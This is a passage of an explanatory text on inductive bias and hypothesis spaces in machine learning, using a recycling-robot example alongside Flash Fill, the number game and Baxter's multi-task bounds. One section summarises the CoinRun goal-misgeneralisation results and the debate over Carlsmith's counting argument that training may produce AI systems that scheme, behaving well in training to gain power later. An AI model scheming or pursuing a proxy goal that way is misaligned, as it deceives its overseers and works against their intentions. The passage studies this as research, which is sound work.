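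A program in this language is a list of conditions, each with an expression to use when the condition holds. An expression joins pieces of text. A piece is fixed text, part of an input cell, or a loop that repeats an expression until it no longer finds anything. The program picks out part of a cell by its start and end positions. Each position is either a number of characters from one end of the cell or a place between two patterns, such as "after the last space". Patterns are sequences of simple units, such as a run of digits, a run of capital letters or a hyphen.

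Patterns in the language cannot contain alternatives such as "digits or letters", and they can use repetition only inside the basic units. Without these restrictions, the system could not efficiently list all the patterns that match part of a string. The conditions at the top level make up for some of this, because they let a program treat dates with slashes and dates with dots separately. SMARTedit, an earlier text-editing system, had no conditions, and Gulwani lists five of his example tasks that it could not handle for this reason.

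Even this small language contains a huge number of programs that fit a single example. Suppose the input is "Ada Lovelace" and the output is "Lovelace, Ada". The output has 13 characters, so it can be cut into pieces in $2^{12}$ = 4,096 ways. A program can also produce each piece in several ways. It could extract "Lovelace" as the second word, the last word or everything from the fifth character on.

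The system never lists these programs one by one, and uses *version space algebra* instead. This means storing sets of program parts and combining the sets:

1. It draws a graph with a point at each of the 14 positions in the output, from before the first character to after the last. An arrow joins each point to every later one, which makes 91 arrows.
2. It labels each arrow with all the ways of producing that stretch of text. Every path from the first point to the last is then a way of building the whole output. The 91 arrows cover all 4,096 ways of cutting it.
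3. It stores the possible starts and ends of a piece separately. If there are 20 descriptions of the start and 20 of the end, 40 entries represent 400 ways of extracting the piece.
4. For a second example, it builds another graph and intersects the two, keeping only the parts that work for both.

A second example that turns "Mary Ann Evans" into "Evans, Mary Ann" would remove "the second word" and "from the fifth character on" from the labels for the surname, but keep "the last word".

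When no single expression fits all the examples, the system divides them into groups, finds one expression for each group, and looks for conditions that separate the groups. It could always fit the examples by giving each one its own group, but it would then learn nothing about new rows. It therefore tries to use as few groups as possible, which is a preference bias inside a restricted space.

Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel product team. Each task had up to ten input-output pairs, and learning took less than 0.1 seconds on average. One round of interaction was usually enough if the user gave an example of each input format at the start, and no task took more than four rounds. The system learned every task he tried that the language could express. The language could not express several others, mostly because they required knowledge of what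 the text meant, as in turning a date into a day of the week.

The speed is convincing, as is the low number of rounds for tasks of this kind. The tests are weaker evidence that the language covers what people want, because the test tasks came from forums that had also informed its design. Still, in their review of inductive programming, Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe Flash Fill as a first mass-market product.

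A colleague's task shows how a program can succeed without following the intended rule. He had a list of web links with visit counts and wanted to keep the counts only for links in a "pictures" folder. The language had no unit for the word "pictures", but the system still filled in the column correctly because the links in that folder were the only ones with six slashes. A file directly in the folder would have had five slashes, so the program would have left out its count.

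Gulwani deliberately accepts this kind of coincidence. His system only needs to find a set of programs that agree on every row of the user's spreadsheet, rather than a unique program. This is reasonable if the user cares only about that column, but risky if they later reuse the program on new data.

He also says that a more expressive language helps people with complicated tasks, but people with simple tasks may have to give more examples to rule out programs they would never want. His system reduces the need for these extra examples by ranking simpler programs higher.

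### Weights and templates

Another common restriction is to allow only rules based on a weighted sum of chosen features. The robot could give each of its five features a weight and accept an object if the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 1 for plastic, 1 for empty and 2 for large, and a threshold of 2, the rule is "plastic and empty, or else large". No choice of weights gives the rule "plastic or empty, but not both".

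The infinitely many possible weights produce only 94,572 different rules over the 32 kinds of object, so the finite-class bound gives 145 examples. When robots infer goals, the weighted sum usually scores outcomes, using features such as the time taken or the distance kept from people. The list of features is then often the strongest restriction, because no choice of weights can express a concern that the list omits.

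*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about order and time. It suits tasks where the sequence matters. A designer can write templates with blanks, such as "eventually A", "never A" and "never B before A", and let the learner fill in the blanks. With ten possible events, these three templates produce 10 + 10 + 90 = 110 rules. The rules include "never bin a bottle before emptying it" if both events are on the list, but not "bin at most three bottles a day", because none of the templates involves counting.

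### One demonstration and four kinds of motion

Physics can also restrict a robot's hypotheses. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, teach a robot arm tasks such as opening latches and turning keys. Objects like these guide the hand's movement, just as a drawer moves only along its runners and a door handle turns only around its axis.

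Their system describes every demonstration as a sequence of four kinds of motion: moving freely, sliding along a surface, moving along a line and turning around an axis. Each step ends with a change of contact or a movement of the gripper. By design, the system discards the exact path and angles, so the policy might be "turn until something gives way" instead of "turn by 40 degrees".

The robot learns and carries out a task in four stages:

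1. A person guides the arm through the task once, and the system divides the recording into steps using the forces, the speed and the gripper.
2. The robot replays the demonstration and pushes gently in other directions. A straight movement could have followed either a flat surface or a rail, and a sideways push distinguishes the two, because a rail resists it.
3. If the robot fails on a new object, a person can demonstrate a correction, which becomes an extra step.
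4. While carrying out the task, the robot follows the resistance it feels, and so recovers the angles and distances that the description left out.

In the main comparison, the robot had to push a part into a puzzle board and turn it past hidden pins. After seeing one demonstration on an orange board, it succeeded in all ten attempts on each of three boards, two of which needed different movements. Trajectory Transfer, which replays the demonstrated path after lining up the camera image, completed the orange board in nine of ten attempts but never completed the other two. Four methods that learned directly from camera images never completed any board, even with 30 demonstrations each.

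Other objects required more help from people. A policy learned on one door lock worked in all 20 attempts on that lock but failed in all 20 on a second lock. It succeeded on the second lock 15 times out of 20 after one correction and 20 out of 20 after another. The robot succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts across four latches, with a separate demonstration of how to grasp each new latch. In an assembly task, the success rate fell from 9 out of 10 to zero when the robot switched to an oval object, and returned to 9 out of 10 after two further corrections. One demonstration therefore taught the robot the basic structure of a task, but not always everything it had to learn.

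The puzzle results are strong evidence that the whole system generalises, but they do not isolate the effect of the restriction, because the system also had a force sensor, a chance to explore and built-in search movements. The four image-based methods failed even on the board they had trained on, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they generalise. The comparison with Trajectory Transfer is more informative because that method mastered the orange board but copied a path that was wrong for the other two boards.

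The restriction also excludes some tasks. Li and Brock say their system would fail at writing or drawing, where the exact path is the goal, and cannot handle soft objects or continuous contact such as peeling. The experiments relied on textured stickers to help the camera, and on force limits set by hand for different objects.

Li and Brock argue that robotics will continue to need restrictions like this even as datasets grow. Small differences in contact can have large effects, and skilled people rarely demonstrate the awkward situations in which a robot gets stuck. These are good reasons to expect that enough data will be hard to collect. Li and Brock also consider it unlikely that a learner could discover such restrictions from data, but these reasons give weaker support for that claim.

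### Guarantees that depend on the restriction

Seshia uses the term *structure hypothesis* for a restriction on the form of what a system is looking for, such as "the program combines parts from this library". Let $C$ be everything the system could in principle produce and $C_H$ the part that the restriction allows. If $\Psi$ is the specification that the result must satisfy, the structure hypothesis is *valid* when

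$$(\exists c \in C : c \models \Psi) \Rightarrow (\exists c \in C_H : c \models \Psi),$$

where $c \models \Psi$ means that $c$ satisfies the specification. In words, if any solution exists, there is one inside the restricted space. Seshia then requires a conditional guarantee: if the structure hypothesis is valid, every result the procedure returns must be correct.

One of his examples is software that reconstructs a readable program from malicious code that its author has scrambled. The software can run the scrambled code on any input and get the output. It finds a program from its library that fits the outputs so far, then looks for a second that also fits but behaves differently on some input. It runs the scrambled code on that input, which eliminates at least one of the two, and repeats this until no such second program exists. In one test it took under half a second to reduce complicated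 loops and conditions to four lines that multiply a number by 45.

If the library contains an equivalent of the scrambled program, the answer is certain to be correct. Otherwise, the software may report that nothing fits, or it may return an incorrect program that matches every output it has received.

The four chosen objects at the bin could lead to the same mistake. Suppose the intended rule is "plastic and empty, or else large". The pot and the box still go in, and the tin and the full pot still stay out. The robot is left with only "plastic and empty", a rule that is wrong about 12 of the 32 kinds. With 85 random objects and all kinds equally common, the chance that no "and"-rule would fit them all is at least 95%, because each is wrong about more than 10% of the kinds. Choosing examples to separate the rules inside a space saves effort partly because it does not test for rules outside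 that space.

Sometimes a designer can prove that a restriction is valid. Seshia considers a controller that decides when a machine should switch between modes, such as the gears of a car. He restricts each switching condition to upper and lower limits on quantities such as speed. This restriction is provably valid if the quantities only rise or only fall within each mode and the system records them with limited precision.

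Engineers use rules of thumb to choose the library for the scrambled programs. When no written specification exists, Seshia takes $\Psi$ to be the "golden" specification that one would ideally have. In the bin example, that specification is the intended behaviour.

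## Ranking the hypotheses that fit the examples

A designer who worries about excluding the intended rule can keep all $2^{32}$ rules and give the implausible ones a low probability instead.

*Bayes' rule* then combines the prior with the examples. For a hypothesis $h$ and examples $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Here $P(D \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the examples $D$ if $h$ is the intended rule, and $P(h \mid D)$ is the *posterior* probability of $h$. Restricting the hypothesis space is the limiting case in which every rule outside the space has a prior of zero, and therefore a posterior of zero, whatever examples the person gives.

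Examples can outweigh a tiny prior, but not a prior of zero. Under the earlier prior that gave the "and"-rules 99% of the probability, "plastic and empty" starts out 3.3 billion times as probable as "plastic and empty, or else large". Suppose the person has a 5% chance of sorting each object wrongly, independently of the others, so that no single example eliminates a rule. Each large, full metal drum that goes in the bin then favours the longer rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, so eight drums are enough to outweigh the prior.

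### The price of keeping every rule

The finite-class bound gave every rule an equal share of the acceptable failure probability $\delta$. If each rule gets the share $\delta P(h)$ instead, the same derivation shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every rule that fits all $m$ random examples has an error of at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The table gives the number of examples that guarantees at most 10% error with 95% confidence.

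| Prior | "Plastic and empty" | "Plastic and empty, or else large" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over the 243 "and"-rules | 85 | no guarantee |
| Equal over all $2^{32}$ rules | 252 | 252 |
| 99% on "and"-rules, favouring short ones | 79 | 298 |

With the uneven prior, the robot needs slightly fewer examples to learn the expected rule than it did with the restriction, and it can still learn the unexpected one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a similar bound for hypotheses that make some mistakes on the examples. The guarantee holds for any prior the designer fixes before seeing the examples, though a badly chosen prior makes it weaker.

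### The number game

So far, the likelihood has only penalised rules that conflict with the examples, but it can also separate rules that fit equally well. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or more accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

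After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings close to 0 or 1 that followed the rule "powers of two". "Even numbers" also fits these four examples, but people hardly considered it.

Tenenbaum explains this by assuming that each example is an independent random draw from the numbers the program accepts. If $|h|$ is the size of the set that hypothesis $h$ accepts, the likelihood of $n$ examples is

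$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

when all of them are in the set, and zero otherwise. This is the *size principle*. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so 16 alone favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. All four examples favour it by $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800 to 1, before any difference in priors. An online tutorial, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, calls the intuition behind this a "suspicious coincidence". If the program accepted every even number, four random draws would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

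The size principle has to be combined with a prior, because on its own it can rank a rule with an arbitrary exception above a simpler one. "Powers of two except 32" has five members and "powers of two" has six, so the four examples are $(6/5)^4$, or about 2, times as likely under the rule with the exception. Tenenbaum's model excludes such rules, and its 5,083 hypotheses are simple mathematical properties and intervals such as "16 to 23".

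The model calculates the probability that the program accepts a new number by adding the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that include that number. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many intervals of similar size fit, so the predicted ratings fall gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did. The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for a version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest fitting hypothesis.

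Eight people are a small sample, and the model has two adjustable parameters. However, Tenenbaum found the same pattern when he taught people new words with photographs. People who saw one dalmatian labelled a "blicket" generalised more broadly than people who saw three. In that experiment, $R^2$ was 0.98 for the full model and 0.83 without the size principle.

### When the examples are not random draws

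The size principle reverses the robot's ranking in the bin example. Suppose the person picked the bottle and the tub at random from all the kinds of object that belong in the bin, and the jar only eliminated rules. The prior gave the four surviving rules weights of 4 : 2 : 2 : 1. The sizes of their sets (16, 8, 8 and 4 kinds) change these to 4 : 8 : 8 : 16. The probability of "plastic" falls from 4/9 to 1/9, while that of "plastic, empty and small" rises from 1/9 to 4/9. The robot is now more likely to keep the full bottle out of the bin, as it should, but it is also more likely to keep out the large, empty crate, which belongs in the bin.

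If the person adds ten more small, empty plastic objects, the robot becomes 99.9% certain of "plastic, empty and small". That confidence is reasonable if the person is drawing from everything that belongs in the bin, since a large object should have turned up by then, but it is badly mistaken if they are just clearing a shelf of small bottles.

Without the random-draw assumption, every rule that fits has the same likelihood, so the ten extra objects do not change how those rules rank. This is correct if the person sorts whatever rubbish arrives, because their rule does not affect what arrives. A designer therefore has to know how the person came to show these examples before using the size principle.

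### Simplicity depends on the language

Many learners rank hypotheses by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write each one down. If a code uses $L(h)$ bits for rule $h$, the matching prior is $2^{-L(h)}$. The robot's original prior, which halves with each condition, corresponds to a code that uses five bits plus one per condition. "Plastic" therefore takes six bits and "plastic and empty" takes seven. If the person might make mistakes, the learner can also count the bits needed to list the exceptions to each rule, and choose the rule with the smallest total.

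The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why this cannot be the whole answer. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date. "Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need the date to define "green".

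The same thing can happen with the bin. Call an object "plass" if it is small and plastic, or large and not plastic. The bottle, the tub and the jar are all small, so "plass" fits them exactly as well as "plastic" does. A robot with a sensor for "plass" can state the "plass" rule with one condition, but must state the "plastic" rule as "small and plass, or large and not plass". If it picks the simpler rule, it will put the large metal drum in the bin and leave the large plastic crate out.

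Changing the language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the old language and the new one. That amount hardly matters for a million-bit dataset, but it can determine how a seven-bit rule ranks. Goldblum and colleagues had to choose a language before they could show that GPT-3 favours simple number sequences, and they used short formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division.

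Goodman's answer was to favour words with a good record in past predictions. This works better for inferring intentions than for predicting the colour of emeralds. The person at the bin thinks in terms of "plastic" and has never heard of "plass", so a rule that is short in their vocabulary is more likely to be what they mean. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in behavioural experiments that people also lean towards simple explanations of uncertain data, even when this hurts their performance. However, someone who prefers simple explanations can still want something complicated.

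### Learning the ranking from earlier tasks

In programming by example, the simplest program that fits the examples is often useless. Given a single example that turns "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace, Ada", one very simple program ignores the input and always outputs "Lovelace, Ada".

*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) therefore uses a ranking learned from earlier tasks instead of relying on simplicity. Each training task had several input-output pairs. A program counted as correct if it fitted all the pairs, and as incorrect if it fitted the first but failed a later one. The method scores each program with a weighted sum of its features and adjusts the weights so that at least one correct program ranks above all the incorrect ones. One is enough because Flash Fill uses the top-ranked program.

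On about 175 Flash Fill tasks, the learned ranking needed roughly 1.5 examples per task on average, compared with 4.2 for a basic ranking. The set of possible programs stayed the same, so the saving came entirely from the ranking. It depends on new users wanting the same kinds of things as the people behind the training tasks. (A pretrained language model can also supply a ranking of this kind, with a much wider range of tasks behind it.)

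### Large spaces with a mild preference

Wilson argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that designers should combine a very flexible space with a mild preference for simple hypotheses. His main illustration is a curve of the form $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$. Instead of limiting the highest power, the designer adds a penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

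which makes high powers expensive. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest curve that fits is the line. If they do not, the learner can still use higher powers.

Wilson fitted three kinds of curve to datasets of different sizes and complexity: one with powers up to 2, one with powers up to 15, and one with powers up to 15 plus the penalty. The penalised curve did at least as well as the other two throughout. He also reports earlier work on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. Networks with a mild preference for this symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better on data where a symmetry held only approximately.

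Goldblum and colleagues tried the same idea with two image-recognition networks. The smaller network did well on small datasets and poorly on ImageNet, which is much larger, while the bigger network did the opposite. They mixed the two networks' outputs and penalised the use of the bigger network, and the mixture did well on both kinds of dataset.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) studied where this preference comes from in ordinary neural networks. They used rules over seven yes/no features, which give 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible rules. To measure a network's prior, they set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time.

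The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With standard settings, the probability of any particular rule roughly halved with each extra bit, so the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. Larger random parameters weakened this preference for simple rules. The simplest rules were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule, but this did not make up for the huge number of complex rules. After training on half the cases, the network with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

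Mingard and colleagues also compared this preference with a hard limit, which discarded every rule above a chosen complexity. If the limit was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually could not fit the examples. Raising the limit above that level made an unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the standard network. A restriction on complexity therefore works best if the designer knows how complex the target is, but the standard network did not need this information.

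This is a strong case for mild preferences when the target is simple or examples are plentiful, but a weaker one against using any restrictions at all. A larger space can take much longer to search, and a guarantee like Seshia's, which depends on the form of the program, can't be stated without a restriction on that form.

### Preferences that nobody chose

The robot's designer can write down a prior and inspect it, but a neural network's preference among hypotheses comes from its architecture and training method, and researchers have few ways of describing it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, point out that even the difference between two standard *activation functions* (the simple functions a network applies to its internal signals) is hard to characterise without training networks and comparing the results. The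 term "simplicity bias" is too coarse to distinguish them, and matching an architecture to a dataset is still mostly trial and error.

Researchers trained over 6,000 small language models, some with activation functions tuned to one type of text. The tuning changed only 128 numbers but improved results on all seven datasets, including web text, program code and mathematics. Functions tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on natural language and code. The ranking of hypotheses produced by the standard functions is therefore a compromise between types of text, and small changes to a network can shift it considerably. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so the effect may be smaller in large ones. The tests measured how well the models predicted text or answered mathematics questions, not directly whether they did what a person intended.

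A well-understood preference for simplicity could also pick the wrong rule, as "plastic" does at the bin. (Simplicity has a further problem when a learner has to separate a person's goals from their mistakes.)

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that showed this kind of failure in an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

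The agent had learned to play well but pursued the wrong goal, which the researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. They expect a network to learn a substitute goal if it correlates with the reward during training and is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. The network could therefore represent the intended behaviour, but its inductive bias had favoured a different one.

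A similar problem arose with colour and shape. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training levels did not show whether colour or shape mattered, and nobody had deliberately given the network a preference for colour.

Later work supports the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that if the coin's position varied over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may only have been better at staying alive, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

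### Measuring bias in bits

Some tasks need much more bias than others. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure the amount as follows. Draw a hypothesis at random from a distribution $p_h$, for example from all the hypotheses that fit the training data. If it has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $q$, the task requires

$$I = -\log_2 q$$

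bits of bias beyond what the training data supply. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates.

In the bin example, $2^{28}$ of all possible rules fit the bottle, the tub, the jar and the small, full plastic bottle. Only 3,683 of these get at most three of the 32 kinds wrong, so getting the error below 10% takes about 16 more bits of information. If the robot considers only "and"-rules, just "plastic and empty" and "plastic, empty and small" remain. The second gets four kinds wrong, so the robot still needs one bit to choose between them, and the restriction to "and"-rules replaces the other 15.

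Boopathy and colleagues estimated the bits for four tasks in two spaces. One was a very broad space of smooth functions, and the other contained the functions that a large neural network learns from different random starting points.

| Task | Smooth functions (bits) | Neural network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
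| New characters from one example each (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For handwritten digits, choosing a neural network supplies most of the bias that the broader hypothesis space lacks. This choice helps much less with Omniglot, where the learner has to recognise unfamiliar characters after seeing each one once. The task requires comparing a new character with the examples, and ordinary networks have no built-in tendency to do that.

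The exact figures are uncertain. Few or none of the sampled hypotheses reach the target error, so Boopathy and colleagues extrapolate from a curve fitted to the errors they observe. The figures also depend on the chosen space and on the test cases. If every test level of CoinRun had its coin at the right-hand end, a hypothesis that moves the agent right would count as a success, and the total would leave out the bits needed to select the intended goal.

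### Counting the unintended hypotheses

Many hypotheses besides the intended one fit a set of examples, and researchers disagree about whether this is evidence of which one training will find. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies the question to schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many goals could give a capable system a reason to scheme, whereas comparatively few are close to the intended goal. If training were about equally likely to find each goal that fits, it would nearly always produce a schemer.

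Carlsmith prefers a looser version of this argument and does not rely on the strict one. He argues that because there are so many ways to be a schemer, we should take scheming seriously unless there is evidence that training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for systems that are trained by ordinary methods, have goals, and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that a parallel argument would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because almost all the functions that fit a training set do badly on new cases. Yet trained networks often do well on them. Belrose and Pope also object to treating all goals as equally likely, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One response is that the count should cover parameter settings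 or short programs, so that simple functions count for more. The success of networks on new cases does not refute such a count.

Belrose and Pope are right about the strict version. The probability that training finds an unintended hypothesis depends on how many there are and how much weight each receives in training. Mingard and colleagues showed how completely these two factors can cancel in standard networks, and that the number of hypotheses can matter more than their weights when the preference for simplicity is a little weaker.

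However, their comparison with ordinary generalisation does not show that unintended goals get little weight, because it concerns new cases that resemble the training cases, and a schemer would also do well on those. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels as long as the coin was at the end, even though it was pursuing the wrong goal. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how much weight training gives to different goals, but they cannot yet say precisely how the inductive biases of two standard activation functions differ.

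## Learning the hypothesis space from data

In the examples so far, a designer wrote down the hypothesis space, and earlier tasks at most helped to rank its members. A learner can also build the space from data. It can use the examples of the current task, or use earlier tasks to find out what kinds of rule people tend to want.

### Rules made from stored examples

A *nearest-neighbour* learner stores every example and gives a new object the same answer as the most similar stored one. The designer doesn't have to write any rules, but does have to choose a measure of distance. For the robot, an obvious choice is the number of features in which two objects differ.

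Suppose the person shows the bottle, the tub and the jar, then a small, full, transparent plastic bottle without a lid, which stays out. With four stored objects, the learner has 16 rules, one for each combination of answers about those four. Each new kind of object doubles the number, so after all 32 kinds the learner can represent every possible rule. But at each stage only one of its rules fits the answers it has received, whereas the unbiased learner still had 268 million rules that fit after four objects.

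That one rule is right about 26 of the 32 kinds. It is wrong about the other six, which are all opaque objects with lids and so resemble the tub. For example, a large, full metal drum with a lid differs from the tub in three features and from the other stored objects in at least four, so the robot puts it in the bin. If the drum had no lid, the robot would leave it out of the bin, because the jar and the full bottle would then be the closest stored objects.

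If the distance counts only the first two features, plastic and empty, the same four examples give the right answer for all 32 kinds. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes the distance measure as a form of inductive bias. This measure is also a restriction. It ignores size, so no number of stored examples could teach the robot a rule about size.

### Adding terms when the language fails

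Another way to build the hypothesis space during a task is to start with a small language for stating rules and extend it when necessary. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed a learner whose only bias is its language, so it can consider every rule the language can express and no others. If the person has labelled the examples correctly but no expression fits them, the language cannot express the intended rule.

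They worked through an example by hand, in which a program learns when to use a particular method of integration. The method solves $\int \cos^7 x\,dx$ as follows:

1. Split off one cosine, which leaves $\cos^6 x \cos x$.
2. Rewrite this as $(\cos^2 x)^3 \cos x$.
3. Replace $\cos^2 x$ with $1 - \sin^2 x$.
4. Substitute $u = \sin x$, which gives $\int (1 - u^2)^3\,du$.
5. Expand the bracket into $1 - 3u^2 + 3u^4 - u^6$, which is easy to integrate.

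The method also works for the fifth power but fails for an even power. The language has no term for "odd integer", so nothing in it fits all three examples.

The program could add "5 or 7" or "any integer except the one that failed". Both fit the examples, but the first wrongly excludes the ninth power and the second wrongly accepts all the other even powers. The program can find a better description by working backwards through the solution. The last step needs a whole-number power of the bracket, so the power left after splitting one cosine off the original power $c$ must be even. This means $(c-1)/2$ must be an integer, which is the definition of $c$ being odd.

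The bias of such a program is in its rule for adding terms. In the earlier case, the intended rule is "plastic and empty, or else large", and no "and"-rule fits once the person has put the large, full metal drum in the bin. A program can always repair its language by adding "or exactly this kind of object", but it would still be wrong about 11 of the 32 kinds. Adding "or large" instead would make it right about all of them. To prefer "or large", the program needs further knowledge, for instance that the recycling lorry has a crane for bulky items.

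Utgoff and Mitchell expected many proposed terms to be wrong, so they wanted the program to add terms tentatively and withdraw them if necessary. In *Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning*, Utgoff (1983) reported on an implementation of this kind of learner, STABB ("Shift To a Better Bias"), which enlarges the language when learning would otherwise be impossible. *Dynamic Bias Is Necessary in Real World* (1991) contrasts STABB with ETAR, which learns robot assembly tasks from examples and narrows the language instead.

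Gordon and desJardins describe both kinds of change as a search through a space of biases, one level above the search through hypotheses. Adding a feature enlarges the hypothesis space, and removing one shrinks it. The search itself takes extra work. For example, a program called PREDICTOR queries the teacher to find out whether it can safely use a smaller space, and these extra queries offset part of the reduction in examples that the smaller space allows.

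### Learning from many tasks

Suppose the household has taught the robot many other sorting tasks, such as collecting empty containers for washing or keeping everything plastic away from the stove. If all those rules depended only on whether an object was plastic and whether it was empty, the robot could reasonably expect the next rule to depend only on those two properties as well. Mitchell's list of legitimate biases includes this kind of analogy, and Baxter gives a mathematical account of when it works.

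His model has three parts:

- The *environment* $(\mathcal{P}, Q)$ consists of the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all possible tasks and a probability distribution $Q$ over them. A task $P$ is itself a distribution over objects and their correct answers.
- The *family* $\mathbb{H} = \{\mathcal{H}\}$ contains the hypothesis spaces that the learner can choose from.
- The *sample* $\mathbf{z}$ contains $m$ examples from each of $n$ tasks, which come at random from $Q$.

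The learner looks for the space that would work best across the whole environment. If $\text{er}_P(h)$ is the error of rule $h$ on task $P$, the loss of a space is

$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \int_{\mathcal{P}} \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{er}_P(h)\, dQ(P).$$

In words, take the error of the best rule in the space for each task, and average over the tasks. The learner cannot calculate this because it does not know $Q$. It can calculate $\hat{\text{er}}_{\mathbf{z}}(\mathcal{H})$, the same kind of average over the examples it has seen. Baxter proves that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every space in the family satisfies

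$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat{\text{er}}_{\mathbf{z}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

provided that

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{8\,\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon/32, \mathbb{H}^*)}{\delta}, \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{8\,\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon/32, \mathbb{H}^n_l)}{\delta}, \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

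The *capacity* $\mathcal{C}$ takes the place of the number of rules in the earlier bound. It is roughly the number of different items in a set when near-identical items count as one. The items in $\mathbb{H}^*$ are the spaces in the family, which the learner compares by their best error on each task. The items in $\mathbb{H}^n_l$ are combinations of $n$ rules, one per task, all from a single space.

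The number of examples needed per task can fall because the $n$ rules must share a space. The learner can use all $nm$ examples to choose the space, but only $m$ of them to choose the rule for any one task. The examples needed to find the space are therefore divided among the tasks.

A simpler count shows this at the bin. Suppose the family contains ten spaces, one for each pair of features, and each space consists of the $3^2 = 9$ "and"-rules over its pair. There are at most $10 \times 9^n$ ways to choose a space and then a rule for each of $n$ tasks. If the rules fit all the examples, the argument behind the earlier bound guarantees an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ when

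$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 9 + \frac{\ln 10 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives:

| Tasks | Examples per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 23 |

The number never falls below 22, because the robot always has to choose among nine rules for each task. (The guarantee covers the average over the tasks, so the robot could still do badly on one of them.)

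Baxter derives a similar result for neural networks in which all tasks share the layers that compute features, but each task combines the features in its own way. With $n$ tasks, $k$ features and $W$ adjustable parameters in the shared layers, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to $k + W/n$. Extra tasks therefore help a great deal when $W$ is large and $k$ is small, but not at all when there are no shared layers and $W$ is zero.

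### What the smaller space costs

Once the robot has settled on plastic and empty, it has nine rules to consider in a new task instead of 243, so the bound for a single task falls from 85 examples to 52. But the robot cannot learn a new task such as putting everything large in a crate for bulky waste, however many examples the person gives, because each of the nine rules is wrong about exactly 16 of the 32 kinds.

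We can calculate how many earlier tasks would justify taking this risk if we suppose that the robot knows the correct rule for each of them. A pair of features that fails for more than 10% of tasks has at most a $0.9^n$ chance of working for all $n$ earlier ones. With ten pairs, the usual calculation shows that after 53 tasks the robot can be 95% confident that any pair that has always worked will be enough for at least 90% of future tasks from the same environment.

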